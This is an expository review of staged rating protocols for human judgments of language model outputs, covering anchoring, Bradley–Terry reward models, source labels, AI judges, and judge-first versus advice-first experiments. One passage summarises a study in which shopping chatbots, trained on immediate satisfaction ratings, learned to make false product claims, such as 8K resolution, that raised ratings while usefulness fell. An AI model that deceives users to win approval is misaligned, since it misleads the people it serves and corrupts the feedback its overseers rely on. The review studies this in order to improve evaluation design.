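# Staged rating protocols for human judgments of language model outputs, and their effect on anchoring

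## How people rate model outputs, and what a second stage adds

Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) rely on people, called raters, to judge which replies are good. Usually, a rater reads one or more answers and gives a single judgment. In a staged protocol, the same rater judges the item, receives new information about it, such as a fact-check or the name of the model that wrote it, and then judges it again. The first judgment comes before the new information mainly to prevent anchoring, which occurs when information sways a judgment more than its value as evidence justifies.

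### Scoring, choosing and the reward model

A rater can score a single answer, typically from 1 to 5, or choose between two answers to the same prompt. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the decision between scores and choices as the largest one in collecting such data, and reports that developers commonly train on choices and treat scores as extra information. This is partly because people use scales differently. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors type in any prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its designers used choices because they saw no easy way to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard. However, a choice only compares answers, and Lambert points out that the winning answer need not be correct and that sometimes every answer is wrong.

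Most choice tasks also let raters show how strong their preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice, though its researchers reduced the answers to A or B for training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed people pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one response drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. After quality checks, the study had 821 five-point judgments from 87 people, including 148 ties.

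Public comparisons of models use votes of this kind. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French government runs for a mostly French-speaking public. By February 2026 the arena had gathered more than 250,000 votes, which the team uses to update a leaderboard every week.

Developers also use this kind of data to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Position*. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response the raters would prefer. Developers then tune the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is used in place of the raters because they could not read everything a language model writes during training.

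Reward models commonly rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a query q and two responses a and b:

P(a preferred to b, given q) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b))

Here R is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. Training raises the scores of the responses that raters chose relative to the ones they rejected.

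Anyone who fits this formula makes strong assumptions about the rater. They assume that each response has a single worth, which one number can express, and that the rater's choice depends only on the gap between two such numbers and on chance. If raters choose a over b 73% of the time, and b over c 73% of the time, they must then choose a over c 88% of the time. The formula leaves out the answer's position on the screen and whatever the rater read a minute earlier. A developer who pools many raters into one R also treats them as one person with one taste. Ghafouri and colleagues question two earlier assumptions behind RLHF, that the rater has a preference at all and that the task captures it. They argue that both hold only to a degree, most plausibly where one answer is clearly better than the other.

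Staged protocols face a further difficulty because R does not include what the rater knew. If one person prefers a before a fact-check and b after it, a developer who feeds both choices into the formula can only treat the change as noise. In principle, the developer could add the fact-check as an input to the score, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does with the user's stored memories in R(q, y, M).

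### What a rater cannot see

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take. Answer X is warm and well organised. It covers what the drug does, includes advice to leave time between doses and a warning about alcohol, and gives the daily limit as twelve 500 mg tablets. Answer Y is two flat sentences: one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. Y is correct and X has only the daily limit wrong, but a rater who doesn't know the limit will probably like X better.

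*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), drawing on earlier work, states that raters often prefer fluent or confident responses even when these are incorrect. A reward model trained on such choices learns the same preference.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, followed what happens next. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings that came at the end of the conversation, before the customer knew how the purchase had turned out. Over the course of training, satisfaction rose while the actual usefulness of the advice fell, to the point where the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example the chatbot claims 8K resolution for televisions that lack it. (In this part of the work another language model played the customer and the rater, so it demonstrates the mechanism rather than how strongly real people would drive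 it.)

### Anatomy of a staged trial

Researchers who study how people take advice have long used a two-judgment design that they call the judge-advisor system. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical version with 348 crowdworkers. In one of the tasks, participants read a short profile of a person, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI system's prediction with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features that it highlighted, which served as a check that they had read it. Finally they made the prediction again, with a new confidence rating. The items here were people's circumstances and not model outputs, but the sequence carries over easily. Applied to the paracetamol case, with invented answers, it runs as follows:

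1. The rater sees the question with X and Y side by side, and nothing about who wrote them or whether they are accurate.
2. The rater gives an initial judgment and a confidence rating: X slightly better, confidence 5 out of 7.
3. The interface stores this answer and blocks any return to it. Otherwise a rater could tidy up the initial judgment after learning the facts.
4. The reveal appears. This is the information between the two answers, here a fact-check stating that the limit is eight tablets in 24 hours and that X exceeds it.
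5. The rater reads a follow-up question, which may repeat the original one ("Which answer is better?") or refer to the reveal ("Knowing this, would you change your choice?").
6. The rater gives a final judgment, again with confidence: Y much better, confidence 6.

It is useful to collect confidence ratings both before and after a reveal, because a reveal can affect raters without changing their choice. For example, a rater who still chooses X after reading the fact-check, but whose confidence drops from 6 to 3, has been influenced by it.

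The second stage takes an extra minute of the rater's time and gives the designer two judgments to compare. Raters form the initial judgment from the text alone, as most users do when they read a chatbot's answer. They make the final judgment after seeing the fact-check, so it is presumably closer to what the person asking about paracetamol would want. The difference between the two indicates how much an answer's appeal depended on what the rater did not know. If the difference is large, X is the sort of answer that should worry a developer who trains on quick votes. A small difference is harder to interpret, because raters may not care about the error or may not have believed the fact-check.

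Other arrangements also produce informed judgments, with less work. The designer can show the fact-check from the start, which makes the order advice-first instead of the staged protocol's judge-first, but then nobody can recover what the rater would have said alone. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) told participants in advance which model responses were true and which were false, and they still overwhelmingly favoured a confident wrong answer over one that admitted ignorance. Without an initial judgment, though, we can't tell whether the disclosure changed any individual's preference. Help can also affect a rating without containing a verdict. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), some raters checked model outputs for a list of errors and also scored overall quality, while others scored only overall quality and never saw the list. The first group's overall scores tracked the errors more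 closely.

Another option is to use separate groups, one with the information and one without. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) did this with 365 participants who chose between a larger and a smaller model. Only one group learned about energy consumption before choosing, and the two groups chose very differently. This design estimates the average effect without the influence of earlier answers, but it cannot show whose judgment the information changed. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer X before a fact-check and 25 prefer it afterwards. Two separate groups would yield the same 60% and 25%. A staged protocol could also show that 38 raters moved from X to Y and three moved from Y to X. Those three responses are worth checking because the raters may have misread the fact-check. The drawback of staging is that raters have already committed to an answer before they give their final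 judgment, and that answer can itself act as an anchor.

Asking raters the same question twice, with nothing revealed in between, measures how often answers change on their own. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* brought ten of its participants back after three days to judge the same pairs, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where the original preference had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". The sample is tiny, and a later tie counts as a change, so outright reversals were rarer than these figures suggest. Still, if a third of raters change their answer after a fact-check, a designer cannot attribute all of those changes to the fact-check. A study can account for this with a re-ask control, a group that answers the same question twice without any new information. The time between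 the two answers should be the same as in the staged group, since answers can drift more over three days than over a minute.

### Where designers have used it on model outputs

Few studies of language model outputs use the full sequence. Much more of the evidence comes from research on advice-taking, AI-assisted fact-checking, peer review and surveys, where people usually judge something other than model outputs. The clearest exceptions are studies of energy use, shopping advice and trust in chatbots, and none of them pairs two competing answers with a fact-check.

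An early case is the Colosseum, an arena from ML.ENERGY, a University of Michigan project that measures how much power models consume. The user votes for the better of two anonymous responses, learns which model used more energy, and then judges whether its performance justified the energy use. According to the rules, the models' names stay hidden until the votes are cast. *Power-hungry AI*, a University of Michigan article about the project, instead describes the names as appearing with the energy information, before the user reconsiders. If the article is right, a well-known name could sway the user as easily as the energy information.

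Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)*, found that the Colosseum was no longer operating and that there was no public analysis of how the energy information had affected its users' preferences. They built their own arena, which pairs models of different sizes from the same family. Users choose a response before they see any energy information because, as is the usual concern in staged designs, knowing about energy beforehand may lead them to favour the model that uses less of it before they have weighed the answers. Users who picked the larger model then learned that the other response consumed less energy, and could switch to it even at some loss of quality. The study covered 694 questions, mostly from students on an online course. Users who had first picked the larger model switched in 41% to 52% of cases, depending on the model family.

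That is a big effect, but the study's design inflates it. Users who had picked the smaller model never got the follow-up question, so votes could move only toward the smaller model, and the final tally also credits every tie to it. These choices account for part of the smaller models' win rate of more than 75% after the reveal. Arriaga and colleagues also don't describe a control that asks users again without the reveal, so some users may have switched just because they were asked to reconsider.

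Liang and colleagues followed their simulations with a staged study of 200 people. Each participant talked to a shopping chatbot through a menu of questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for the one trained on ratings made after a simulated outcome. The two chatbots look equally good on the initial ratings alone, which is a strong argument for the second stage. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they roughly serve as a control for the effect of being asked again, although they selected themselves into that group by not buying.

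*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the largest and newest study, showed each of 5,151 American adults one correct or incorrect chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants reported their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it, saw the correct answer, and reported both again. They rated the answer's accuracy only before the reveal, which makes sense because a later rating would mostly measure whether they had read the correct answer. This study comes closest to the paracetamol case, but its repeated questions are about the chatbot rather than the answer, and participants have no rival answer to switch to.

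compar:IA stops just short of the design. Its users vote blind, and the site then shows them the models' names and an estimate of the energy each response took, as Termignon and colleagues describe, but it does not ask for a second vote. One more question at that point would turn each vote into a staged trial.

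## Anchoring in ratings: what it is and how it is measured

Whether the risk of anchoring justifies asking raters a second question depends on how much their ratings shift when they see information such as a fact-check first, and on how much of that shift is error.

Anchoring is the part of a rater's shift toward an earlier value or answer that exceeds what that value or answer justifies as evidence. Suppose a rater would give a chatbot's answer 4 out of 5 on her own, then learns that a colleague gave it 2. If the two are equally good judges and have the same information, it is reasonable for her to move to 3. If she moves to 2.5, only the last half point is anchoring. In practice, nobody knows exactly how much weight the colleague's score deserves, so a researcher who only observes the shift can't tell how much of it was an error.

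### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

One way to isolate anchoring is to show people a number unrelated to the question they will answer. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Because the spin carried no information about the United Nations, the whole difference between the groups is anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) recounts this result as background to its tests of language models used in place of human raters.

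Jacowitz and Kahneman turned such results into an index in 1995. It divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors. The index is calculated the same way for ratings. Suppose one group of raters sees answer X, the chatbot reply with the wrong paracetamol limit, next to the words "previous rating: 1", and another group sees it next to "previous rating: 5". If the first group's average rating is 3.2 and the second's is 4.0, the index is (4.0 − 3.2) / (5 − 1) = 0.2.

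This index does not measure any shift that the high and low anchors have in common. Suppose a third group sees no previous rating and gives X an average of 4.4. Then seeing a previous rating has lowered the scores in both of the other groups, even where that rating was a 5, and the 0.2 does not reflect this. A study of anchoring therefore needs a group without an anchor as well as groups with different anchors.

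Raters may also believe that a randomly drawn "previous rating" is a colleague's opinion, which it is sensible to give some weight. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separates this reaction from anchoring by presenting the same numbers in two ways, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable reference source. The index for the random number measures anchoring, and the increase in the index when the source is reliable measures how far the respondent takes the source into account. The respondents were language models, but the method would work equally well with people. Jhang also takes logarithms of the estimates and the anchors before dividing, so that being out by a factor of 1.5 counts the same for a small quantity as for a large one. This step is unnecessary on a five-point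 rating scale.

Many anchors that raters see are not numbers but labels or suggested answers. The label "AI-generated" doesn't correspond to a point on a scale from 1 to 5, so researchers can only report how much the average rating differs with and without it. When the anchor is a suggested answer, they can compare how often raters give that answer with and without seeing the suggestion.

### Effects that resemble anchoring

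The halo effect is one of several effects that can look like anchoring. It occurs when a good impression of one quality raises the rating of another. A rater who likes the warm tone of answer X may also score it highly for accuracy, even though nothing she saw earlier influenced that score. Staging doesn't prevent this in the initial judgment, because the cause is in the answer itself, but the fact-check may correct it in the final judgment.

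A position effect is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as on the left. A simple test is to swap the answers' positions for half of the raters. If each answer gets more votes when it is on the left, the cause is position.

Compliance is harder to rule out. A compliant rater changes her answer because she thinks the researcher wants her to, even though her opinion hasn't changed. Staged protocols are particularly prone to this, because a rater who reads a fact-check and is then asked "Would you change your choice?" can easily guess which reply looks cooperative. The re-ask control doesn't detect compliance, since that group has no reveal to comply with. A better check would be a group that receives a true but irrelevant reveal, such as the year paracetamol first went on sale. If many of those raters switch too, compliance is probably at work. Compliance is unlikely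 to explain anchoring in general, though. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite reviews that found anchoring in courtroom sentencing, negotiations and property valuation, and found that it persists when people know about it, have expertise or stand to gain from being accurate.

### Why anchors pull, and what staging can do about it

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. People start from the number in front of them, adjust it until it seems plausible, and stop too soon. Someone who starts from 65 stops at the top of the plausible range, and someone who starts from 10 stops at the bottom. On this account, anchoring should get worse when people are in a hurry. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found this for anchoring on AI suggestions.

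A second explanation is selective retrieval. To decide whether an answer deserves more or less than a 2, a rater looks for reasons why it might deserve a 2, so faults come to mind more readily than merits. She then relies on those faults when she gives her own score. Requiring her to list reasons for a higher score should help, though giving her more time would not help much.

Third, the anchor may change only how people use the response scale. After seeing a 1, a rater may feel that a 3 is generous and give a 3 to an answer she would otherwise have rated a 4, even though her view of the answer hasn't changed. If so, the effect should shrink or vanish when she expresses her view in another format, for instance by choosing between two answers.

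Under all of these explanations, the reveal cannot affect the initial judgment in the judge-first order. The explanations differ on how it affects the final judgment and the judgment of the next item in the session.

If insufficient adjustment causes anchoring, the rater starts her final judgment from her own first answer and may move too little away from it (self-anchoring), so staging would replace one anchor with another. If selective retrieval is the cause, staging should help more. The rater gathers her own reasons before she sees the fact-check, so her final judgment should be less one-sided than that of someone who read the fact-check first, although her reasons will tend to favour her first answer.

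With scale distortion, a reveal that rates X "1 out of 5 for accuracy" could lower the rater's final score just by changing what a 4 means to her, and a designer would mistake this for a change of mind. She would also still remember the 1 out of 5 when she gives her initial judgment of the next item, so staging would offer less protection as the session goes on. A designer who suspects this can keep numbers out of the reveal, or ask for choices instead of scores.

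### Suggested answers and displayed scores

Organisations often save time by having an AI system propose a label and asking a person to check it. *Bias in the Loop* studies this arrangement experimentally. Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value for one year and one type of emission, "according to the AI", and the participant decided whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, basing the wrong ones on real language model errors, so they could check each decision against a known answer. Participants saw every suggestion before judging, which makes the design advice-first rather than staged.

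The experiment varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether participants had to type in the correct value when they rejected a suggestion. It also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

Neither early errors nor the bonus made a meaningful difference to how people treated later suggestions. Having to supply the correct value led people to reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This advantage disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and time spent. Someone who looked only at the wrong suggestions might well attribute the higher acceptance rate to anchoring,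 when participants were partly avoiding extra typing.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the accounting rules. Anchoring on the AI's value may explain some of the 69% they missed, but many people who don't understand the rules would presumably have picked a wrong value by themselves. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot separate these explanations or estimate how strong the anchoring was.

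*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the missing comparison between labels that people produce entirely by themselves and labels that they produce by checking a model's. It also cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before judging tended to go along with it even when it was plainly wrong. Agreement between raters is a misleading test for this effect. Beck and colleagues point out that raters who have all seen the same suggestion can agree because it influenced all of them.

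Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A displayed answer therefore doesn't influence every rater equally, and the average effect in one group of raters may be a poor guide to the effect in another.

### Source labels

Raters may also know, or think they know, who wrote an answer. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects trust. They asked 40 people with no medical background to each rate their trust in 12 answers to health questions on a five-point scale. Health professionals had written half of the answers and GPT-4o the other half. The researchers labelled each answer "human-authored" or "AI-generated" regardless of its true origin, and no participant saw the same answer under both labels. The label was on the screen throughout, so the study had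 no initial ratings made without a label for comparison.

| Who wrote the answer | Trust when labelled human | Trust when labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Overall, people trusted answers 0.13 of a point more when they were labeled as human (3.80 against 3.67). This effect is small, and true authorship had a larger one, as people trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.23 of a point more than the professionals'. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the label more when it named a human, and at the text of the answer more when the label was "AI-generated". So the label seems to affect how carefully people read as well as the score they give. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), from a partly overlapping team, includes a survey of 142 people with results in the same direction.

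This may not count as anchoring. The labels were uninformative because the researchers assigned them without regard to who wrote each answer, but participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who believes that chatbots make more medical errors than professionals do can reasonably trust an answer labeled "AI-generated" a little less. The label's effect is anchoring in the strict sense only if it is larger than the adjustment that would be justified if the label were true, and the experiment didn't measure this.

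The effect can be a great deal larger. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw one kind of label throughout, or none. In fact, people had written all of the comments with some help from AI, so these were not model outputs in the usual sense, and again there was no judgment before the label. Participants rated how logical each comment was, from 1 to 5. The averages for the faulty comments were:

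| Label | Average rating of faulty comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The labels noticeably changed scores only for comments that contained a fallacy. People who saw the two human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that they read less critically.

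It is puzzling that the unlabelled group was as strict as the people who believed they were reading AI text, since most readers would presumably assume that a person wrote an ordinary news comment. On these figures, the human label made people more lenient, and the AI label hardly made them harsher. *Label Effects* had no unlabelled group of human participants, so it can't be used to check this. It is also unclear why the gap was several times larger here than for the health answers. Participants in the fallacy experiment saw one label 32 times in a row, which may have strengthened its effect, and judging an argument is a different task from deciding whether to trust medical advice.

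For someone rating model outputs, the more relevant label is usually the model's name. Public arenas hide the names until after the vote so that they don't influence it.

### Expectations set in advance

Hiding a model's name on the screen doesn't help if raters have already heard how good the model is. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. They first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of participants, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Participants rated the model, used it to generate an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms, and then rated it again.

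Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. The gap on a separate measure of usefulness and ease of use was smaller, at 4.21 against 3.96 out of 5. After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but a gap remained. The quality of participants' work depended on the model they actually used, not on what they had read about it.

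This sequence closely resembles a staged protocol, with hands-on use as the reveal. But the misleading description came before the first rating, so the initial judgment was already inaccurate, and experience corrected only part of the error. A staged protocol protects the initial judgment only from the reveal. Whatever raters learned beforehand, from the instructions or from the news, still affects it.

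Morabito and colleagues go further and conclude that ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model itself. They point out that the change in people's impressions correlated with whether the model had met their expectations, and hardly at all with the quality of their work. I put less weight on this than they do in their title.

The quality scores came from GPT-5 and correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, roughly the same as the correlation between human raters. With a measure this noisy, an effect of quality on people's impressions could go undetected.

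Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, found a similar pattern in two experiments (N = 1,260) with people and language models. They used opening statements to raise or lower expectations, then asked for ratings of suggestions of equal quality. Higher expectations led to better ratings, and the distortion grew with the gap between the suggestion's expected and actual quality. People tended to adjust their ratings without being aware of it. If that holds for raters of model outputs, asking them whether a description influenced them will not reveal much. The cue came before the judgment, so these experiments did not use a judge-first design either.

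### The previous item

Raters usually judge many items in a row, and each item can affect the rating of the next. A rater who has just given a 5 may anchor on that score and stay near the top of the scale, or she may do the opposite and mark down a decent answer because the previous one was excellent. These effects can cancel out in the average but still distort individual ratings. Showing the items in a different random order to each rater keeps the effects from favouring any particular answer, but doesn't remove them.

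Staging adds a complication because every item after the first follows a reveal. A rater who has learned from three fact-checks that confident answers were wrong will probably read the fourth more suspiciously, so her later initial judgments no longer match an ordinary user's. Beck and colleagues found that three early errors changed nothing, which is mildly reassuring, but their participants had to notice the errors themselves, whereas raters who read a fact-check are told about them. A designer can test for the problem by comparing initial judgments of the same item when it comes first and when it comes late in the session.

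### AI judges

AI judges, which developers increasingly use alongside human raters, are also sensitive to earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight language models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. Across 185,271 valid scores, seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition than when the prompt omitted this information. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

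It is less certain whether this is a pull towards the number. When GPT-4.1 rated one piece of creative writing, prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9 all had nearly the same effect, so the model may have been responding to the news that the text had failed before rather than to the size of the score. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard the prior score on another text, its ratings stopped varying with the number but were still 0.46 of a point lower than with no prior score. An anchoring index that compared only high and low prior scores would have been about zero and missed this drop.

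Jhang tested whether asking models for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce anchoring. For random anchors, the average index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. These figures are descriptive and give no reason to expect the method to help in general.

Neither experiment included human raters, and there are good reasons not to extend the results to them. Each model call started afresh, without the fatigue or the memory of earlier items that a person brings to a long session. Repeated calls to one model are also not a sample of different people. Studies that compare people and models directly disagree about whether labels affect both in the same way. In *Label Effects*, both the AI judges and the human participants trusted answers with a human label more. But when Nahar and colleagues gave three models the same comments and labels as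 their human participants, the models' ratings stayed largely stable, while people's ratings of the faulty comments differed by almost a full point.

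## Judging before seeing the information

The case for asking raters to judge before the reveal rests on four premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others:

1. Information that a rater sees first pulls her judgment further than it should.
2. A judgment that she makes without the information escapes that pull.
3. When she then sees the information, she keeps what was right in her first answer and corrects what was wrong.
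4. Her final judgment is therefore better than the one she would have given in the advice-first order.

A designer who only wants raters' unaided opinions can stop after the initial judgment, so it doesn't matter how well they revise. A designer who plans to use the final judgment needs all four premises to hold.

Several experiments have varied whether people make a judgment before seeing advice, though none asked them to rate a language model's answers. Participants judged X-rays, criminal cases or photographs of meals, with help from a real or simulated AI system. These tasks have right answers, so researchers could check whether the advice made judgments better or worse.

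### The pull of information seen first

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI system showed its confidence that each finding was present, and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it, and could then revise their diagnosis.

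The 60% threshold helps separate anchoring from a sensible use of evidence. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one at 59%, so the triangle adds almost nothing to the confidence figure beside it. The advice-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. The judge-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. They had settled nearly all their answers before any triangle appeared, so their 15-point rise probably reflects the X-rays themselves. The difference between the two rises suggests that the triangle's effect was roughly 13 points, and the curves the researchers fitted to the full data give the same gap.

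Seeing the AI's advice first had less effect on diagnoses of critical findings, where mistakes were most dangerous. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical, 76% of advice-first diagnoses agreed with it, compared with 65% of judge-first ones. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, but it is plausible that people look harder at the evidence when an animal's life depends on it.

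*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with larger samples. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three mock criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and contradicted the statements only in the last case. The advice-first group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, then gave their own judgment with the assessment off the screen. The judge-first group did these two steps in the opposite order.

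In the case with the wrong assessment, 66% of the judge-first group were right before they saw it, compared with 37% of the advice-first group after they had seen it. In the two cases with correct assessments, the advice-first group did better, with 63% getting both right, compared with 35% of the judge-first group before they saw the assessments. Judging first keeps both correct and incorrect information from influencing the initial judgment.

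The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and a scale of guilt from 0 to 100. Wrong advice moved the average judgment about ten points in the wrong direction, from 18 to 28 where the statements pointed to innocence and from 80 to 71 where they pointed to guilt. Correct advice moved it only two to four points in the right direction, which could have been due to chance. The researchers had removed all ambiguous statements from the cases, so participants hardly needed correct advice. The results may therefore understate how much it helps a rater who does need it, such as one who doesn't know the safe limit for paracetamol.

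These results support the premises that early information influences a judgment and that an unaided judgment avoids that influence. However, they compare people who had not yet seen the advice with people who had, so they do not show what happens to a good initial judgment after the person sees the advice.

### What people do when the advice arrives

In Fogliato's study, eight radiologists judged cases before seeing the AI's diagnoses. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, and only about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so switching would often have improved their answers. They kept their correct first answers but also most of their incorrect ones, perhaps because of self-anchoring.

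Agudo's participants made the opposite mistake. After the judge-first group saw the AI's incorrect assessment, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43%. Only 10 of the 74 ended up agreeing with the AI, while another 32 finished on "medium", the middle of the three-point scale. Moving to the middle may well seem sensible when a source that has seemed reliable disagrees, but here it turned correct answers into incorrect ones. A designer who counts only complete reversals would miss most of this drop in accuracy.

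A 2026 conference study of 151 economics students in Hanoi found a larger effect with advice from a language model. The students answered one multiple-choice question about a reading passage. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate a response that deliberately argued for one particular wrong option. Of the 72 students who answered before seeing it, 29 were right at first and 15 were right afterwards, so at least 14 students gave up a correct answer. The number who chose the recommended wrong option rose from 24 to 43. Average confidence barely changed. Thirty of these students had also received guidance towards the correct answer before they began, but the number of them who were right still fell from 14 to six.

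Of the 49 students who saw the same response immediately, 22 answered correctly. About a third of the group chose the wrong option that the response recommended, as did about a third of the judge-first students before they saw any advice. The response therefore seems to have had little effect when it came first and a large effect when it came second, the opposite of what advocates of judge-first would expect. The students who saw it immediately may simply have ignored it and answered the question, while those who had to answer again may have taken the request as a hint that they were wrong. The study had no re-ask control and put only one question to groups of 30 to 49 students, so it is limited evidence, but it does show that people can abandon a correct answer after committing to it.

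The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing something close to their daily work, which may explain why they held on to their answers when the others did not. They also saw only numbers, while the students read an argument, and some kinds of help mislead people more than others. A paid rater who judges chatbot answers on unfamiliar subjects is presumably more like the students.

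### Whether the final judgment is better

The premise about revision therefore fails in both directions, which weakens the conclusion that depends on it. The direct comparisons of accuracy do not rescue that conclusion:

| Experiment | Judge-first, after seeing the advice | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues, 150 people: right in the one case with wrong advice | 43% | 34% |
| Agudo and colleagues, 260 people: right in all three cases with wrong advice | 31% | 30% |
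| Fogliato and colleagues, 19 radiologists: share of all findings diagnosed correctly | 90% | 91% |
| Hanoi students: right on the one question, with wrong advice | 21% | 45% |

Only the difference in the Hanoi study is larger than chance would easily produce, and it favours advice-first. The 34% in the top row is the advice-first group's accuracy with the AI's assessment on the screen. Their accuracy was 37% when they judged again without it.

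Two earlier experiments, in which lay people predicted how criminal defendants would behave, also found little effect from judging first. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen reported marginal gains from this order in 2019, while a later study by Fogliato's own group detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance.

Small overall differences can conceal a trade between two larger ones. On the findings where experts are most likely to agree, Fogliato's judge-first radiologists were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, against 96% for the advice-first group. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, against 62%. The judge-first order thus cost two points when the advice was good and gained four when it was bad. If the advice is right in a share q of cases, the net gain in percentage points is

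4 × (1 − q) − 2 × q

which is positive only when q is below two thirds. This AI was right on 94% of all findings. The four-point gain is no bigger than its margin of error, so nobody should treat two thirds as a general threshold. Still, the more reliable the information, the less there is to gain by delaying it. A designer whose reveal is a careful fact-check should not expect staging to make the final judgments much more accurate, and had better have another reason for it, such as an interest in the initial judgments themselves.

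The extra step did not slow the radiologists down. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on an image, although individual speeds varied so much that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The judge-first group found the AI less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is worrying, because a disagreement is exactly when a second opinion is most valuable.

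### Making people think before they accept advice

Another argument for judging first is that it makes people think for themselves. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision. Checklists and compulsory pauses in medical diagnosis are examples. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether such steps reduce over-reliance on AI.

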